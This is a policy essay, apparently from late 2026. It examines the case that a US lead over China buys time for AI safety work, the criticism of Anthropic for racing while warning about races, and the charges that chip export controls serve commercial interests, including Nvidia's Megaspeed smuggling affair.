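A lead over China belongs to American developers as a group, and no single company can use it for safety work on its own. If Anthropic waited 90 days while OpenAI did not, OpenAI might overtake it. The frontier would then advance almost as fast as before, leaving little extra time for safety work. Competition among American developers could use up the whole lead before any of them had devoted a month of it to safety.

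Amodei's answer is to write the longer wait into a law that binds everyone. He told ChinaTalk that Western companies can coordinate in a way that the United States and China cannot, because one law can cover all the companies. He now says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Häggström objects that a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do.

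Other developers seem willing in principle. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the September essay. Karpf agrees that competition is making AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself, especially under the guidance of the company now in the lead.

The government has offered less than Amodei wants. A White House accord has encouraged other developers to take steps similar to Anthropic's on outside evaluators, but Trump has rejected new federal rules. Bessent puts the responsibility on the companies, according to *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026). When Axios asked him about executives who call for regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down." In the same interview he said the country could not lose its lead to the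 Chinese. A company that slowed down on its own would not help protect the country's safety or its lead.

### Warning against the race while running it

The safety-margin argument can also justify going faster. A bigger lead allows a longer delay, so a developer can always say that it should get further ahead first and slow down later. The argument sets no point at which the developer should stop extending its lead and start using it to slow down. Bauschard finds a contradiction in Amodei's September essay, which warns that AI could escape human control but also insists on a decisive American advantage in AI.

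*The MisAnthropic Statement* makes a similar charge against the whole company. Its signatories object that Anthropic describes self-improving AI as a threat to human control and a way for a few people to gain too much power, "yet races to build it first". They call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuse it of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. The Center for AI Safety organised the statement and published it on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading.

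The signatories include Steven Pinker, Judea Pearl, Max Tegmark and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 names by 24 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* that the Center also says Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage. The charge most relevant to the safety margin concerns Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. Without such a commitment, outsiders have only the company's word that it will ever use its lead for safety work.

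Amodei's second essay, published 12 days after the statement, contains the nearest thing to a reply. He has long said that Anthropic wants a "race to the top", in which it sets an example of responsible practice and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to follow. He denies that this means hurrying to finish a safe AI before someone else finishes a dangerous one. He says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

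But Amodei concedes much of the charge. He writes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz takes this as an admission that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set an example, and that its rivals will copy the racing as well as the example. He points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can influence others from second place.

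Amodei and the signatories therefore disagree less about what Anthropic is doing than about whether its good influence outweighs the speed it adds. The 14-day wait and the six-week postponement are evidence that the company will give up some time, but both are short. In 2025 Amodei imagined spending a quarter of a two-year lead. A quarter of today's seven-month lead would be about seven and a half weeks, so the six-week postponement is nearly in proportion, but only one company has made it.

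### Talking to Beijing while holding back chips

A joint slowdown would let the United States delay for longer without falling behind. Anthropic acknowledged in June that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-funded developers in more than one country, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The controls may make such a slowdown harder to arrange. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how, in 2021 and 2022, a general American concern about AI misuse turned into a policy of slowing China down. Anyone in Beijing who sees the history that way will suspect that an American safety proposal is another attempt at containment.

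The terms would look unattractive to China too. If both countries stopped improving their models for a year, China would still be seven months behind at the end, and American developers would have added far more chips in the meantime. But some tools for enforcing controls could help both sides trust an agreement. Astral Codex Ten notes that tags recording where chips are and how they are used would make smuggling harder and also help governments monitor a pause.

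The talks of autumn 2026 give some evidence about whether controls and cooperation can coexist. In September, Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, met in New York and discussed rogue AI agents and the risk of terrorists or other groups using AI for cyber or biological attacks. That month Trump also hosted a Chinese state visit, and the White House took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline was probably not working by early October, when Axios reported that the United States still planned to propose an incident-warning system. Trump had said the week before that he did not want an AI safety deal with China.

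BIS issued the remote-access rule in November, days before Trump left to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Rhodium Group calls the rule the biggest move on technology controls of Trump's second term.

Four years of chip controls had not prevented these talks, so the two policies can coexist when the subject is narrow. Amodei believed in early 2025 that earlier American delegations had found little Chinese interest in AI safety, and the controls evidently didn't stop that interest from growing. But a hotline doesn't require either side to give up any AI capability, and the September talks took place while Chinese developers could still legally rent American chips. Whether the contacts continue under the November rule will be better evidence. Even that won't show how Beijing would respond to a proposal for shared speed limits, since the plainest public refusal this autumn came from Trump.

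Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that Amodei said in December he would support a pause in frontier development, a step beyond pacing, only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. Under such a freeze, h in the budget would be 1, and the United States could wait as long as it liked without using up any of its lead. The lead would still insure against cheating by giving Washington some months to discover a secret Chinese project and respond before it caught up.

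## Charges that the argument serves commercial interests

Amodei runs a company that sells AI models, and the chip controls he recommends would weaken some of its competitors. Since early 2025, critics have said that this commercial interest explains his support for the controls, or at least that people should be warier of his claims about them.

### What American companies could gain

Critics charge that the controls benefit American companies commercially in three ways. Chinese developers with fewer chips make weaker rivals to Claude and ChatGPT. American developers can keep their prices up if fewer cheap open-weight models come close to theirs in quality. And chips that Nvidia can't sell to China become available to American buyers.

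Export controls affect prices indirectly. Once a Chinese developer has released a model's weights, an American business can run the model on American chips whatever the export rules, so controls protect prices only by making later Chinese models worse or slower to arrive. If copying continued, an 11-fold compute gap might put Chinese models nine months behind instead of seven. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*), or about $11 billion over two months. Most customers wouldn't leave as soon as a Chinese model caught up, but if a tenth of that $11 billion were at risk, the delay would be worth over $1 billion to Anthropic.

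Whether ending chip sales to China would give American buyers more chips depends on how scarce the chips are. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that legal sales to China worsen a serious shortage. The January 2026 rule allows China up to one H200 for every two in the United States. If Nvidia could not make any more H200s and China took its full share, ending those sales would give American buyers up to 50% more H200s. But Chinese customers have bought so few that ending the sales would have given American buyers almost no extra chips in 2026.

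### Who has made the charge

An early version of this charge came from a writer on Chinese AI, in response to Amodei's January 2025 essay on DeepSeek. *Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?* points out that Anthropic charged some of the highest prices in the world while DeepSeek charged some of the lowest, and that Anthropic had not yet released a reasoning model. It argues that Amodei therefore had to play down R1 before launching a competitor. The writer also found the essay jarring after Amodei's benevolent *Machines of Loving Grace*. But *Machines of Loving Grace*, published three months before R1, had already proposed blocking or delaying adversaries' access to chips. Amodei therefore can't have got the idea from DeepSeek's success, though that success may explain when he wrote about chips at length.

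Nvidia made the charge that spring, after Anthropic published a note supporting the AI diffusion rule and asking for stricter limits on how many chips some countries could buy without a licence. The note mentioned smugglers who hid chips in fake pregnancy bellies and packed chips alongside live lobsters. Nvidia's spokesperson dismissed these accounts as "tall tales" and said that America "cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI" (TechRepublic, *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My!*, 2025). Anthropic answered that "national security is bigger than the interest of any single company" (Nolan, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*, 2025).

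Both stories were based on real cases. TechSpot describes a 2023 case in which Hong Kong customs officers arrested two people with 70 high-end graphics cards and 617 pounds of lobsters, and another in which a woman entered China with 202 Intel processors under a false belly. Both cases were small, and Intel's processors were not AI chips. But Anthropic was right about the larger point, since smugglers had brought hundreds of thousands of AI chips into China by the end of 2025.

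People often cite David Sacks's accusation of October 2025 in the debate over chip export controls, but he was complaining about state laws on AI. Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture here means getting the government to adopt rules that hurt a company's competitors more than the company itself. The Decoder reports that Sacks's dispute with Anthropic centred on the company's support for a California law on transparency and whistleblowers.

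A dispute closer to chip policy arose in July 2026, after Kimi K3 had alarmed Silicon Valley. Some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Huang led a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, and 77 organisations signed it, according to PPC Land. Anthropic was the only leading American developer that declined to sign. Sacks and others accused the company of using safety to defend its business model, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

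Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that he had never advocated such a ban. He conceded that it would "protect US AI companies from competition", but said this was not his goal. He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. The first two measures would also protect American companies by making Chinese models worse. Still, a company that wanted only protection would have preferred the ban, which would have immediately taken Chinese models away from American customers.

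Sacks repeated the accusation in August. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow leading developers and spare smaller ones, for example by exempting companies below a certain revenue. This is a reasonable defence of its safety proposals, but it doesn't apply to chip controls, which restrict Chinese developers and Nvidia.

Anthropic had more money at stake after its share offering in November. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, as Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s record $81.3 billion IPO triggers public doubts over safety*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Ma quotes New Constructs, a research firm that expects open models to keep closed ones from making a profit. In *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public*, Scherer (2026) pointed to nearly $900 billion in spending commitments,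 which the company will struggle to meet if its prices collapse. Karpf had argued in September that Amodei's proposals for slowing AI development all benefit Anthropic, while accepting that Amodei believes what he says.

None of these critics was writing mainly about chip controls, and *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", doesn't mention them. Anthropic's filing is better evidence of its interest. Zhou (2026) writes in *The China Clause* that the company warned investors that distillation could let competitors launch cheaper products. It also warned that further changes to export controls could affect the price and terms of the computing power it buys, so it does not treat the controls as purely a commercial benefit.

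### Where the other large companies stand

OpenAI and Google would also benefit from weaker Chinese rivals, but they have been less keen on export controls than Anthropic, which suggests that this interest alone is not enough to make a company lobby for them. Sam Altman of OpenAI told CNBC in 2025 that controls might miss the right target because people would build chip factories or find other workarounds. "My instinct is: That's hard," he said, as quoted by Windows Central. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote to the leaders of Congress in May that "strategic compute" was a matter of national security. That could justify export controls, but it could also justify helping companies build American data centres.

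OpenAI's and Google's restraint may have a less flattering explanation. Controls help every American developer, including those that don't lobby for them, so a company can leave the arguing to Anthropic and stay on good terms with Nvidia and the White House.

The claim about access to chips has better support. In late 2025 Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers satisfy American demand before selling advanced chips to China and other countries under arms embargoes. Microsoft supported the bill publicly and Amazon's cloud unit told Senate staff privately that it did too, according to a report cited by Reuters. Anthropic also backed it, and Nvidia opposed it. Cloud companies stood to gain preferential access to scarce chips, according to Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill*.

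investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025) reports that the bill's backers also favoured a clause letting "trusted entities" export chips without a licence, which would have made it easier for them to equip their data centres abroad. The cloud companies therefore supported limiting Nvidia's exports while loosening the rules on their own. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI* objects that the bill covered even older chips that posed no threat to national security.

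| Company | What it sells | Position on chip limits | Open-weights letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed models | Wants tighter controls, backed the GAIN AI Act | Did not sign |
| OpenAI | Mostly closed models | Altman doubted in 2025 that controls would work | Signed |
| Google | Closed models, cloud computing | Took no public position on the GAIN AI Act | Signed |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing, software | Backed the GAIN AI Act | Signed |
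| Amazon | Cloud computing | Backed the GAIN AI Act in private | Signed |
| Nvidia | Chips | Opposed the GAIN AI Act | Led the campaign |

State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) notes that Amazon signed the letter Anthropic refused to sign, even though Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor. Nvidia strongly supports open models and has a commercial reason to, since everyone who runs one needs chips.

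### What the advocates have given up

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called it the first such limit by an American AI company. An Anthropic executive put the cost in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", perhaps 2% to 3% of the company's revenue, which was running at about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025. Anthropic also expected to lose some of the business to rivals, according to *Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups* (Hughes, 2025).

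Giving up a few hundred million dollars is a real cost to Anthropic, but that figure may overstate the sacrifice. A lawyer quoted by TRT World thought the immediate commercial effect might be modest, because many of the affected companies were already choosing Chinese models. The refusal also protects Anthropic's business by making it harder for Chinese developers to copy Claude. If export controls are worth over $1 billion to the company, the refusal is compatible with self-interest.

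Anthropic has taken other risks for its position, such as quarrelling in public with Nvidia, whose chips it depends on. Export controls have also hurt Anthropic directly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models over a security flaw whose seriousness Anthropic disputed, and the company took both models offline for nearly three weeks. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as at odds with much of its industry and the government, although its customers were still paying premium prices.

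Many people with no AI model to sell also support the controls, which is the best reply to the charge. Biden's officials wrote the first rules in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 and the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0. Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026) reports that Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, testified that chip sales to China were like "selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race".

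But this support for the controls rests mostly on other grounds, such as military use. It shows that a person can want the controls without profiting from them, but it is little evidence of whether a lead would compound. The people who have argued most for compounding are closer to the industry. Amodei runs an AI developer, and Aschenbrenner started an AI investment fund around the time he published his essays. The AI Futures Project is the clearest exception, since it makes the compounding argument but sells neither models nor chips.

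### Who pays for the research

Much of the research on chips and AI comes from think tanks, whose donors also have interests. Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has funded RAND, CNAS, IFP and Epoch AI. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. A think tank fellow may also work for an AI company. Tarun Chhabra was both Anthropic's head of national security and a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution when he presented *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* to the Senate (Chhabra, 2025).

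These connections are less worrying because the organisations have also published findings that Anthropic would not like to hear. Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent speed-up, and IFP, which supports controls, expects even a much wider compute gap to add only several months to the lead. Donors can still influence which questions researchers study, which is harder to detect than a biased estimate. Foundations worried about advanced AI have probably paid for more work on American leads than on, say, the cost of controls to Malaysia.

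### Nvidia's interest and the Megaspeed affair

Nvidia has more money at stake than Anthropic gave up. Huang valued the Chinese market at $50 billion in 2025, about 12% of the current annual revenue of Nvidia's data-centre business. The actual loss is smaller while chips are scarce, because Nvidia can sell the chips to other buyers. Its larger worry is long-term competition from Huawei. Like Amodei, Huang presents a policy that suits his company as good for the country.

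Huang has also been unreliable about smuggling. For years he said that Nvidia's chips were not reaching China, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026). That claim became hard to maintain because Nvidia could not account for chips missing from Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company.

Megaspeed rented Nvidia-powered computing to Chinese customers. Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to the company. Nvidia says it acted voluntarily and never received a formal warning from the government (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Also in 2025, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, called the official in charge of export controls to ask about the investigation.

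Megaspeed denies that its chips went to China. US officials suspect its former chief executive of spying for China, which Beijing calls a smear. Croucher (2026) reports in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* that Singapore found insufficient evidence against her in an inquiry into false declarations, but barred her from returning because she had misled the police about her role. Holt (2026) reports in *DOJ charges exec who worked with Megaspeed for allegedly redirecting NVIDIA chips* that the US Justice Department charged an executive in December over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips. The executive had worked with Megaspeed. No court has yet ruled on the allegation.

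Huang answered questions under oath behind closed doors for about 11 hours on 1 December. In his prepared statement, he said that Nvidia had complied with the law and that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. According to Gregory Meeks, Huang had accepted by the end of the day that some Nvidia chips had been diverted there, but that doesn't establish whether Megaspeed diverted any.

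The committee's Republicans said Huang could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made, or why it had stopped. Brian Mast called this "willful blindness" (Curi, *Willful blindness*, 2026). Huang also said he had learned of the June 2025 block "quite a bit later". Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, testified the next day that he had told Huang about the block "right away" and that Huang had accepted it (Inquisitr, *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed*, 2026).

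At a public Senate hearing on 3 December, Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of boosting Nvidia's profits by putting national security at risk, and asked why the government had let him (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Meeks asked why officials had not told Nvidia of their concerns. He also said Huang had revealed that the administration, which decides on Nvidia's licences, asked the company for a donation towards the White House ballroom.

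The affair is a good reason to distrust Huang's assurances about where chips go, but it has no bearing on whether controls help Huawei. That depends on what Chinese factories produce and what Chinese buyers choose, which people other than Huang can observe.

### Testimony and arguments

A commercial interest is a reason to trust someone's word less, but not a reason to discount an argument that others can check. If Amodei says that a developer with more chips can run more experiments, people can judge the claim by the reasoning and data behind it. If he says that Anthropic's unpublished results show research speeding up, they have to decide how far to trust him. By the same standard, Huang's admission about diverted chips deserves more weight than his earlier denials, because it went against his interest.

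Outsiders can check much of the evidence about the compute gap with satellite photographs, customs records and company accounts. But companies that could lose from tighter controls hold the most important missing figures. Nvidia has its own sales records, and the big American cloud companies won't say how much compute they rent to Chinese firms.

The claim that automated research speeds up further research relies much more on what its advocates say. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its agents were running for about three eight-hour workdays for every human workday, but that figure doesn't measure discoveries. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled is more useful, but Anthropic decided what METR could publish. Both companies gain if investors believe that their research is accelerating, and Anthropic also gains an argument for the controls it wants.

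The claim that American developers can keep a lead from leaking also depends partly on information that only they have. Anthropic can see which accounts appear to be copying Claude, and only American developers know how far their unreleased models are ahead of the public ones. These developers have a reason to blame distillation for Chinese progress, because doing so makes a competitor's success look like theft. But no company has special knowledge of whether a lead would become national power or whether the United States would use it well.

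Outside evaluators could reduce this reliance on trust if they were independent enough, but Karpf doubts that they would be. He points out that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators who work beside its staff for much lower pay may apply to join them. He prefers government supervisors with the power to punish, as in banking. Anthropic could make a quicker improvement by letting METR publish the redacted evidence.
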